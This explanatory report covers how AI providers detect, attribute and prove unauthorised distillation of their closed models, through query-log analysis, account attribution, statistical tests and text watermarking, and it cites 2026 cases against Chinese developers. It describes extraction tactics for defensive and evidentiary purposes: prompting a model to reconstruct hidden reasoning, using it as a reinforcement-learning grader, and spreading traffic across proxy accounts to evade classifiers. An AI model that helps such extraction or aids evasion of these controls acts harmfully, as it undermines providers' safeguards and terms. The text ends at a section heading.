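# Detecting and proving unauthorised distillation of a closed AI model

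## Distillation and the five facts an accuser must prove

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller or weaker, and its developer hopes to give it some of the teacher's ability for far less than that ability cost to build. The method works even on a closed model, whose owner keeps the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) private and only lets outsiders send it prompts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell this kind of access to their leading models. All three forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, and in February 2026 Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese developers of doing so. To prove such an accusation, an owner must show several separate things, which follow from how distillation works.

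### From prompts to a student

Developers usually distil a language model by collecting prompts, having the teacher answer them, and fine-tuning the student on the resulting pairs (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further.

The prompts largely decide what the student will learn, so a developer who wants a student that programs better sends programming tasks. Good prompts are expensive to produce in bulk, so Libon and colleagues count a distiller's stock of distinct prompts separately from the number of queries it can afford. Each prompt can look ordinary on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an approximate example, an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and support every insight with complete reasoning. Many honest customers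 would write something similar, but they would not send variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The distiller next collects the model's answers, normally through the provider's API, the interface by which one program sends prompts to another. The simplest distiller, which *DistillGuard* (2026) takes as its baseline, sends each prompt once and saves the reply word for word. A more careful one repeats a question if the first answer was wrong, then throws out bad answers and cleans up the rest. The filtering and cleaning happen on the distiller's own computers, so the provider's logs contain the answers it sent but no record of which ones were used for training.

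Fine-tuning then adjusts the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the teacher's text. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made of tokens t₁ to t_L, the training pushes up the average

(1/L) × Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

where each p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's text up to that point. A student that has gone through this tends to score the teacher's phrasing higher than an unrelated model would. That leftover familiarity is useful to an accuser: Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, use this same average as one of their signals of distillation.

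Older forms of distillation trained the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token the teacher picked. Many providers have since restricted access to those probabilities because of the extraction risk, so anyone distilling a closed model now works mostly from the text it generates.

### Answers, reasoning traces and grades

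The student can train on final answers alone, but it generally learns more from reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer, because these also teach it how to break up a problem. Providers know this, and some hide the full traces. Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI shows only summaries of the reasoning of its o-series models and that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4, although summaries also serve other purposes, such as speed.

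Distillers have looked for ways around the summaries. According to Anthropic, accounts it traced to the Chinese company DeepSeek gave Claude a completed response and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. This reconstruction may not match the reasoning that produced the answer, but a student model can still train on it as a reasoning trace.

A teacher can also act as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student generates its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic says the same DeepSeek accounts sent Claude grading tasks with a marking scheme attached, which made Claude the source of the scores. A student trained this way might never train on a sentence the teacher wrote. The provider's logs would still contain the queries, but the student would probably contain much less of the teacher's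 wording for a test to detect.

### What makes it unauthorised

Distillation is not suspicious in itself, so an accuser must prove more than that one model was distilled from another. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" in the same announcement that accuses its rivals, and notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), which aims to prevent unauthorised distillation, also starts from the point that the technique is widely used. Even the three US security agencies that accused Chinese companies in September 2026 accepted that distillation is "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research", in an advisory quoted in *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026).

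Any wrong in distillation usually starts with a breach of the provider's terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users, forbid them to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and separately forbid automated extraction of output. Businesses and developers sign a different agreement. The US government edition of that agreement, which the government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026, forbids using output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with OpenAI's products and services, apart from a "Permitted Exception". The May 2025 version defined that exception to cover classifiers and similar sorting tools that the customer keeps to itself, and the fine-tuning of OpenAI's own models.

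Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) bar customers from using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", and from helping anyone else to do so.

These are restrictions on use. OpenAI and Anthropic agree that the customer owns the output, and Google does not claim ownership. This affects the legal claims the three companies can bring.

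Much then depends on the meaning of "compete", which is not among the terms defined in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement. Anthropic explains its restrictions in more detail than the others. *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train tools for jobs like sentiment analysis or summarisation, and prohibits general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation. But the list of prohibited uses also includes "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is how a customer would usually train a sentiment classifier on Claude's labels. Anthropic presumably means that item to apply only to competing models, but a defendant's lawyer could still use the ambiguity.

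A developer may also lack permission because of where it is based or who owns it. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and OpenAI and Google limit access to listed countries or regions. A developer outside the permitted regions breaks the rules by logging in at all, whatever it does with the answers.

Deceptive access, through false identities or resellers who run networks of accounts, suggests that the people involved knew they had no permission. It doesn't show what they lacked permission for, since a programmer in a blocked country who buys access from a reseller only to get help with code is also gaining access deceptively.

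### The five facts

A complete accusation of unauthorised distillation therefore has five parts.

1. Collection: somebody gathered a body of outputs from the teacher.
2. Attribution: that somebody was the accused developer, or acted for it.
3. Use in training: the developer trained the suspect model, the one under accusation, on those outputs.
4. Lack of permission, with knowledge of it: the developer had no right to use the outputs in this way, and knew that.
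5. Consequence: the training made a difference, for example by improving the suspect model or by costing the teacher's owner business.

An accuser can have strong evidence for some of these facts and none for the others. Suppose a company called Alder sells a closed model. In March, 600 accounts send that model two million mathematics problems in the same template. In July a rival, Brock, releases a model that is suddenly good at mathematics. Alder tests Brock's model and finds convincing traces of text from its own model.

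Alder can now use its logs to prove that someone collected its answers, and the test is good evidence that Brock trained on Alder's answers. But the 600 accounts belong to a reseller that won't name its forty customers. Someone also posted a large set of Alder's answers on a public website in April, and Brock says it trained on those in good faith. Alder's logs and test results would look much the same whether Brock bought the answers from the reseller or downloaded them from the website.

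Alder therefore cannot yet prove attribution. It cannot prove knowledge either, because Brock may never have agreed to Alder's terms or known whose model generated the data. Nor can it prove consequence, because Brock also switched to a stronger base model that spring, and nobody outside Brock can tell how much of the improvement came from each change. An email in which a Brock engineer orders the queries from the reseller would prove attribution and be strong evidence of knowledge, but Alder would still have to show that training on the data contributed to the improvement.

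Different facts call for different evidence. Query logs bear on collection, and account, payment and network records bear on attribution. Watermarks, planted fingerprints and comparisons of behaviour bear on use in training. Contracts, messages and signs of concealment bear on permission and knowledge, while benchmark results and sales figures bear on consequence. People who build the technical tests tend to be careful about these distinctions. *Stemma* (2026), which presents a method for testing whether one model derives from another, describes its scores as statistical evidence of a possible relationship. It warns against using them as the sole basis for enforcement and recommends reading them alongside licensing and development records.

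### Access to the suspect model

The tester's level of access to the suspect model limits what a technical test can measure. With black-box access, the tester can only send prompts and read the text that comes back. With white-box access, the tester can inspect the weights, because the developer has published them or must hand them over under a court order or contract. Some APIs return next-token probabilities along with the text, an intermediate level that Chen and Du call grey-box access.

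An owner who suspects a rival's closed model will normally start with black-box access, so it matters whether that is enough to prove distillation. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tries to establish distillation "from API access alone" when the teacher's text carried a watermark, a statistical pattern that the owner can detect with a secret key.

A method labelled black-box can require access that some APIs don't offer. Chen and Du give that label to a signal that measures the share of positions at which the suspect's most likely next token matches the teacher's. To measure it, the tester has to feed the suspect the teacher's answer up to each position and see how it would continue. Not every API lets a user start the model's reply, and Libon and colleagues note that Anthropic removed this option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

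### p-values and error rates

A statistical test starts by assuming that the suspect model is innocent, in a sense the tester must define. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that assumption is true. A small p-value means an innocent model would rarely produce a result that extreme.

Chen and Du's method makes this concrete, because they build the innocent models themselves. They fine-tune 50 copies of a small model on ordinary reference answers, with no contact with the teacher, and another 50 on the teacher's reasoning traces. Every model gets a score for how closely it tracks the teacher. If k of the 50 innocent models score at least as high as the suspect, then

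p = (1 + k) / (50 + 1).

If two of the 50 innocent models do so, p is 3/51, or about 0.06. If none does, p is 1/51, or about 0.02, which is the lowest value possible with 50 innocent models, however blatant the copying. With only five, the lowest possible value would be 1/6, or about 0.17.

The tester picks a threshold and flags every model that scores above it as distilled. Suppose one of the 50 innocent models and 45 of the 50 distilled ones score above the threshold. The false-positive rate, the share of innocent models that the test wrongly flags, is then 2%. The true-positive rate, the share of distilled models that it correctly flags, is 90%. A lower threshold flags more models of both kinds. A true-positive rate therefore means little on its own, since a test that flags every model has a true-positive rate of 100%.

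In Chen and Du's experiment, scores from single answers were nearly useless. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best signal caught just under 10% of the distilled cases. When they combined the evidence from 500 questions, the two groups of models separated completely. However, they assumed that the owner already knew which logged questions the suspect had trained on, so an accuser would need good evidence of collection and attribution before running the test.

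A p-value of 0.02 does not mean a 2% chance that the suspect is innocent, because that chance also depends on how plausible the accusation was beforehand and on whether the test's innocent models resemble the suspect. Chen and Du's innocent models learned from reference answers alone. A suspect whose developer had legitimately trained it on another model's reasoning traces would fit neither of their groups, and might get a low p-value without having been trained on the teacher's outputs.

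## Finding extraction campaigns in query logs and tracing them to a company

Chen and Du's test works only when the owner knows which of its answers the suspect trained on. To find out, the owner has to search its query logs for requests that look like someone gathering training data, and work out who sent them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described extraction campaigns in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI named companies they held responsible, but Google did not.

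### What a provider records

A provider normally keeps each prompt and reply, with the time and the account that sent the request. It also sees the IP address, which identifies the internet connection used, and the request metadata, such as which software sent the request and with what settings. The account's records include an email address, a payment method and sometimes an identity check. Anthropic has not said which metadata it relies on, presumably because distillers would then remove it.

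These records can have gaps. Some business customers have arrangements under which the provider keeps none of their prompts or replies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform for biologists in blocked countries that hid its requests to Claude behind a service with this type of arrangement. Customers who reach Claude through a cloud company have an account with that company and pay it, so the cloud company, rather than Anthropic, may hold the records that would identify them.

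### How a campaign stands out

Anthropic uses several classifiers that sort traffic into suspicious and ordinary to find distillation, along with tools for finding accounts that act together. It checks prompts for very high volume on a few subjects, heavy repetition of the same structure, and content that would be unusually useful for training a model.

Repetition is probably the easiest of these to measure. A provider can strip out the parts of each prompt that vary, such as the particular maths problem, and count how often the remaining template recurs. One customer who uses a template 50,000 times has probably built a product around it. If 300 apparently unconnected accounts all use the same template, the provider has reason to check whether they pay with the same cards or start and stop at the same times.

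The range of subjects is a weaker clue, and of little use by itself, because both narrow and broad traffic can plausibly suggest extraction. Anthropic treats a narrow focus as suspicious. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that covered a wide variety of tasks. Google inferred from that variety that the sender wanted to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning ability in languages other than English.

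Requests for reasoning traces are stronger evidence. Many honest users ask a model to show its working, but few have any use for the full internal reasoning that the provider has replaced with a summary. The prompts in Google's case included an instruction about the language of Gemini's internal reasoning, which Google took as an attempt to make the model reveal that reasoning. A distiller may also leave signs of having first tested ways to extract the reasoning, which an ordinary customer would have little reason to do. Anthropic watched one laboratory send over twelve thousand test requests, each using a different method to extract Claude's reasoning, and then build a larger campaign on the few that had worked.

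Even a good classifier can flag more innocent accounts than distillers' accounts, because distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers, and its classifier flags 90% of the distillers' accounts and 1% of the innocent ones. It will flag 900 distillers' accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts will belong to distillers. Neither of Anthropic's two disclosures gives error rates for its classifiers. Toner (2026), who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, warned in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that many ways of clamping down on distillation would probably flag legitimate activity too.

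Links between accounts can help show that they belong to one operation. If several hundred of the flagged accounts share a handful of payment cards and send the same template within seconds of each other, this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The provider still has to find out who runs the operation, which could be a reseller or a large customer with disorganised billing.

### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

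On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running separate campaigns against Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total and generated over 16 million exchanges. (An exchange is presumably one request and its reply.) Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

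Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, based on matching IP addresses, request metadata and signs of common infrastructure. In some cases, it said, other companies had also confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms. It then gave more specific grounds for each company it accused.

The accounts Anthropic traced to DeepSeek had identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. This suggested to Anthropic that someone was spreading the work across accounts to get more done and avoid detection. The similarities are good evidence that the accounts belonged together, but a reseller's accounts could look the same. Anthropic linked the accounts to DeepSeek through request metadata, which it says it traced to specific researchers at the company. Another clue was that some prompts were requests for censorship-safe alternatives to questions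 about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, which a Chinese developer would have an obvious use for in training its own model.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, used hundreds of accounts of different types through several access routes, which made the campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. Most of the campaign targeted coding, data analysis, computer vision, and the use of software tools and computers by a model. It later targeted Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic attributed the campaign to Moonshot using metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

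A match like that is stronger evidence when the matching detail is rare. An unusual username that an engineer also uses on a public coding site would be strong evidence, but a common surname would be nearly worthless. Some metadata comes from the sender's own software, so a sender could fake it. But there is no obvious reason for anyone to frame Moonshot's senior staff, and carelessness seems a much more likely explanation.

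Anthropic attributed one campaign to MiniMax using metadata and infrastructure, then checked the campaign's timing against the company's public product roadmap. Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model that Anthropic believed the company was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, the accounts redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

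The roadmap is better timing evidence than the quick switch, because an unrelated customer would have no reason to time its queries to MiniMax's release schedule. The switch shows that whoever controlled the traffic was paying attention and could move a lot of it at once, which would be true of a distiller but also of a software company that wanted the best available coding model for its programmers.

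Anthropic published a description of its evidence, saying it was doing so "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". It did not release the metadata, the account records or a sample of the traffic, so outsiders cannot check whether its high confidence is justified.

### The larger accusation against Alibaba

In June Anthropic made a bigger claim against Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that develops the Qwen models. In a letter dated 10 June, which Reuters described in a story carried by Euronext, Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

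By September Anthropic had raised the figure to over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, averaging more than two million a day. That is consistent with its reported peak of nearly 3 million in a day.

Anthropic says that Alibaba's system added a fixed prompt to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and that Alibaba then saved the transcripts and converted them for fine-tuning. A classifier can detect a repeated template like this prompt. Anthropic also says that the transcripts helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it gives no evidence for this, and it could not ordinarily learn this from the requests Claude receives.

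The September report accuses seven Chinese companies: Alibaba, the three from February, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July, about 80 times the figure it had given in February.

### What OpenAI and Google reported

OpenAI made its accusation in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement. In a passage that The News quoted, OpenAI said that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been developing ways around its access restrictions, through third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access US AI models and obtain outputs for distillation".

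The statement about code is the most serious part, because a program written to collect outputs for distillation would show the sender's purpose, which a provider can only guess from request counts. The statement's value as evidence depends on how OpenAI knows about the code and whether DeepSeek's staff wrote it as part of their jobs.

In testimony to the same committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen behaviour consistent with distillation from several major Chinese developers, not only DeepSeek, and from some university laboratories. OpenAI had also reported attacks from Russia. It says distillers now use its models to filter data and replace human feedback, as well as to write training examples.

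Just Security treats OpenAI's disclosure as corroboration of the pattern Anthropic described. That seems fair, since two competitors looking at different platforms both concluded that DeepSeek's staff were collecting outputs through intermediaries. But OpenAI's observations can't confirm that any particular account at Anthropic belonged to DeepSeek unless the companies compare the accounts themselves.

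Google Threat Intelligence Group says that the attempts to extract Gemini's abilities came from private companies and researchers around the world, but it names none of them. It recognised the campaign of 100,000 prompts in real time and took steps to protect Gemini's reasoning traces, which did not require knowing who was responsible. A provider that wants to accuse someone has a harder choice, because banning accounts early limits how much they can extract but also stops the provider from gathering more evidence. Anthropic saw the MiniMax accounts switch to the new model only because those accounts were still active.

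### How resellers and proxies hide the customer

The accused companies mostly reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to American models in places where the models are not on sale. Suppose an engineer at Brock, the rival in the earlier example, sends a prompt for Alder's model to one of these resellers, which forwards it from one of its thousands of accounts. Alder sees the reseller's IP address and payment card, along with a throwaway email address. It has a complete record of the request, but that record may not mention Brock.

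The name on the account may belong to a victim of theft. Anthropic says that proxy services use stolen payment cards and API keys stolen from legitimate companies. (An API key is the password that a customer's software sends with each request.) An investigator who relied on the name of the key's owner would accuse the company it was stolen from.

Proxy services also mix traffic from different customers. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. The network spread its traffic across Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. In the Alibaba case, Anthropic found that some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator can't safely attribute all of an account's requests to one company. Anthropic would have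 had to sort the traffic request by request. The accuracy of its total of 151 million exchanges depends on that sorting, which it does not explain.

Spreading traffic across accounts also makes each account look ordinary. The table shows Anthropic's figures for several campaigns, divided by the number of accounts and days.

| Campaign in 2026 | Days | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
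|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 45 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak | 1 | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 10 | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 |

These are averages of rounded figures, and some accounts must have been much busier than others. Still, a per-account usage limit would have done little against most of these campaigns, because many ordinary users send a chatbot six messages in a morning.

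Prompts from a company's real users are also hard for classifiers to detect, because they lack the repetition of a template. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded requests from Kimi's customers to Claude, showed those customers Claude's replies as if they were Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It says that DeepSeek did much the same, and that Xiaomi saved conversations between its own models and their users and replayed them through Claude. Forwarding requests is not distillation in itself. A company might do it only because its own model was overloaded or not good enough, which would be dishonest towards its customers but would not involve training on the answers.

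A reseller can replace the IP address, payment card and email, but it normally has to pass on the prompt. Prompts from a company's engineers may contain file names, internal project names or the names of colleagues. Anthropic probably read many such prompts, because it describes some cases in great detail. For instance, it knew that Zhipu's employees had switched from one Claude model to another because they thought the second had weaker safeguards.

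Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic concludes from this that MiniMax built it to collect conversations for training. The choice of models is weak evidence for that, because customers in China can easily get Chinese models and would go to a reseller for American ones. Secret ownership by an AI developer would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic does not say how it established the ownership.

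### What shared indicators add

Distillers spread their work over several providers, so each provider sees only part of it. Alder may know that 600 accounts belong together without knowing who runs them. Suppose another provider, Cedar, has banned 40 accounts that shared two payment cards with Alder's 600, and one of the 40 was registered with a Brock company email address. Neither provider has much of a case alone, but once they compare card numbers, Alder has a lead connecting its 600 accounts to Brock.

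Alder would need to check the lead, because the cards may belong to a reseller that served Brock and forty other customers. But Alder would now know which company to ask about, and could search the prompts for Brock's project names.

Anthropic says it shares technical indicators, which are details others can search for, such as an IP address or a distinctive prompt, with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. In their September 2026 advisory, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators correlate their activity. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also recommended sharing threat information.

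Sometimes one provider's logs contain evidence of a campaign against another provider. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave hacking challenges to another American laboratory's leading model and had Claude grade the answers. Anthropic could see that somebody was collecting and scoring the replies, whereas the other laboratory would have seen only a customer asking for help with security puzzles.

Sharing can also make one mistake look like two independent findings. If Alder wrongly attributes a set of IP addresses to Brock and passes them on, Cedar may find the same addresses in its logs and announce that it has seen Brock too. Cedar's announcement would add no evidence against Brock, because it rests on Alder's error. Anthropic's statement that industry partners had observed the same actors is therefore strongest as evidence if the partners identified those actors from their own records, but Anthropic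 does not say whether they did.

### Conversations bought second-hand

A developer can also train on a model's outputs without querying the model itself. Some proxy services and third-party applications record the conversations that pass through them and sell the transcripts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought exchanges with Claude from data vendors who had obtained them this way. The users may not have known that anyone was saving their conversations.

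The provider's logs are much less useful when a company buys third-party conversations with the model. The logs contain all of these exchanges, but they are ordinary requests from ordinary users. They share no template and none came from an account belonging to the buyer, so there may be no campaign for a classifier to find. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop but describes buying third-party conversations as an elusive route.

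To trace such a sale, the provider would need something from outside its own systems, such as the vendor's invoices or a copy of the dataset. If it had a copy, it could search its logs for the same text. Claude is unlikely to write the same 800-word answer twice, so exact matches on long replies would show which accounts the conversations came from. If most of those accounts used the same application, that application would be the likely source of the leak. The provider would still need a record of the sale to connect the data to SenseTime.

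Buying transcripts from a reseller also separates the developer from any deception, because the reseller would be the one using false identities. A query log can't show whether the developer knew where the transcripts came from.

### From collection to training

A provider that has proved that a company collected its model's outputs still has to show that the company trained on them. The first thing to check is whether the company collected enough outputs to make a difference in training.

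A developer can distil a model with fewer exchanges than DeepSeek's 150,000, which is itself far below MiniMax's 13 million. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, a well-known early distilled model, on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. DeepSeek used more, about 800,000, to distil its own R1 reasoning model into smaller ones. Mahmood estimates that DeepSeek's first distillation of American models probably took only a few accounts and a few thousand samples. Anthropic says its own distillation experiments produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns harvested.

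So 150,000 exchanges would have been enough to be useful. They might have produced fewer training examples than that, because distillers discard bad answers and use some exchanges for other work. For example, most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were used to clean up material that Zhipu had already extracted. Even a dataset large enough to train on may never be used.

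Heavy traffic can have innocent explanations, such as benchmarking. AI developers routinely test their rivals' models to compare them with their own. A laboratory that ran fifty benchmarks of 1,000 questions each, three times over, would send 150,000 prompts, and they would arrive quickly, in fixed templates, on a few subjects that matter to AI developers. Benchmarking on that scale could explain the volume of traffic Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, but it would take about 87 times as many prompts to match the volume attributed to MiniMax.

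The content of DeepSeek's prompts is harder to explain as benchmarking. A tester needs Claude's answer, and perhaps its score, but has no obvious reason to ask Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed response. A benchmark also wouldn't need censorship-safe alternatives to political questions. The grading tasks are more ambiguous. Anthropic took them as a sign that Claude was supplying rewards for reinforcement learning, but developers also use strong models to grade their own models' benchmark answers, and the two kinds of request could look identical in the logs.

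For MiniMax, the more plausible alternative explanation is programming. An AI coding assistant may send a request each time it reads a file or runs a test. A thousand programmers whose assistants each sent 200 requests a day would reach 13 million in 65 working days. Their requests would also concentrate on coding and tool use, which is what Anthropic observed, and they would probably switch to a better model as soon as one came out. A company can also use a model for both programming and distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax did so with Claude, using it for internal software development as well as distillation, and Anthropic says something similar about Alibaba. A company's total traffic may therefore overstate how much of it was distillation.

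University research is another possibility, at least for the unnamed researchers in Google's report and the university laboratories in OpenAI's memo. Toner notes that academics commonly distil models from the major companies, and that most people regard this as legitimate so long as the distilled models don't compete commercially with the originals. A research project could plausibly use a hundred thousand prompts.

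None of these explanations would excuse a company that had used false identities to get around a regional ban, and none of the accused seems to have offered one in response to the reports. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. The public defence has been more general. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". This may be a reasonable complaint about Anthropic's motives, but it does not dispute the account records, and it is closer to a defence of distillation as normal practice than a denial that Alibaba did it.

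A provider's logs can contain evidence of training when the accused has used the model it allegedly distilled to build its training system. Anthropic says that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor training runs. Such requests could contain dataset names, run settings and error messages from training. Anthropic may also have learned about the purchased transcripts from these requests, since SenseTime's purchases would not have appeared in the ordinary traffic.

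Such a record would be far stronger evidence than any count of exchanges, because it would show that the company had trained a model on the outputs. The owner would still have to connect that model to the one on sale, because developers train many experimental versions that they never release.

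## How a watermark in a model's text passes to a model trained on it

An owner usually needs evidence from the suspect model itself, because few distillers will have the teacher run their training, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Searching the teacher's logs for the suspect's answers won't provide that evidence, because a student writes new text instead of repeating the teacher's. The owner can instead watermark the teacher's text before anyone collects it. Researchers designed watermarks to identify AI-written text, but some also leave a faint trace in a model that trains on enough watermarked text.

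### How a secret key can steer the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, and the software running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", the model might assign 40% to "grey", 35% to "overcast" and the rest to many less likely tokens. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the top token, so the choice is no longer random.

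To watermark a model's text, the software puts a secret key and the last few tokens, called the window, through a hash function. This produces a number that looks random and can't be predicted without the key, and that number influences the next token. The same key and window always produce the same number, so the owner can later check a text using only the text and the key, without the model. The owner recomputes the number at every position and tests whether the tokens agree with the key more often than they would by chance.

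### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, used the number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. Every window gets its own split, so "strong" might be green after "results were" and red after "results look". Their simplest version forbids red tokens, which damages the text wherever only one token makes sense. For example, "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", but an even split would forbid it half the time.

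Their more practical version keeps every token available but favours the green ones. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each token a raw score, the logit, and the watermark adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. This multiplies each green token's probability by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2, before the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. If "strong" is green, "good" is red and each had a 50% chance, "strong" now has an 88% chance. But a red token that had a 99.9% chance still has about 99.3%. The mark therefore builds up where several tokens are likely, so that the probabilities are spread out (high entropy).

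To test a text, the owner counts its green tokens. If the green list always holds a share γ of the vocabulary, T tokens of unmarked text should include about γT green ones. For a count of G green tokens,

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

gives the excess in standard deviations. Unmarked text reaches a z above 4 only about three times in 100,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried this on about 500 passages of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green and δ set to 2. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens instead of 100, and 98.4% of them passed the threshold of 4. Most of the misses were low-entropy passages, typically ones in which the model was reciting something it had memorised.

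### Watermarks that leave the probabilities alone

The green list changes the model's probabilities, which can make its writing worse. A watermark is "distortion-free" if each token's probability, averaged over all the random-looking numbers the hash function could produce, is exactly the one the model gave it.

Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, described the first well-known scheme of this kind in 2022, while on leave at OpenAI. For each candidate token v, the key and the window produce a number R_v between 0 and 1. If the model gives that token a probability p_v, the software picks whichever token has the largest value of

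R_v^(1/p_v).

Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key produces 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey". The two values are 0.32 and 0.41, so "grey" wins. If the probabilities had been 0.9 and 0.1, the values would have been 0.46 and 0.03, and "overcast" would have won. Across all the numbers the key could produce, "overcast" wins 60% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. This happens because −ln(R_v)/p_v behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p_v. The token with the shortest wait wins, and since the rates add up to one, each token wins with probability p_v.

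Winning tokens tend to have high values of R. The detector adds up −ln(1 − R) over the tokens of a text. The sum averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text. Aaronson found that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal. The scheme is usually called Gumbel, after the probability distribution used in an equivalent form of the rule.

Its main drawback is that a given prompt and key always produce the same answer, and the text can get stuck in loops. Meta's watermark, *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), restores some variety by switching at random between two keys. Google's SynthID-Text gets its variety from a tournament, which *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes step by step.

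In a three-round tournament, the software first draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. It uses the key and the last four tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round. The candidates are paired, a 1 beats a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The four winners go on to the second round, where their 0s and 1s are new, and the winner of the third round becomes the next token. That token will tend to have more 1s than a token drawn directly. The detector averages the 0s and 1s over the whole text, which gives about one half for unmarked text. Most of Google's experiments used 30 rounds.

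With two candidates per match, the tournament is distortion-free for each token. Google also tested it on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. Thumbs-up rates for marked and unmarked text differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant.

The guarantee is narrower than the name suggests, because it holds on average over all the numbers a key could produce, whereas a provider with one key gets one set of numbers for each window. Alder's key might favour "grey" after "cold and" in every answer its model writes. The main version of SynthID-Text uses each window to steer the text at most once per response, but it can use the same window again in the next response. Someone who reads one answer will see nothing odd, but a distiller who collects a million answers will collect the same small preferences many times over.

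### What the student learns

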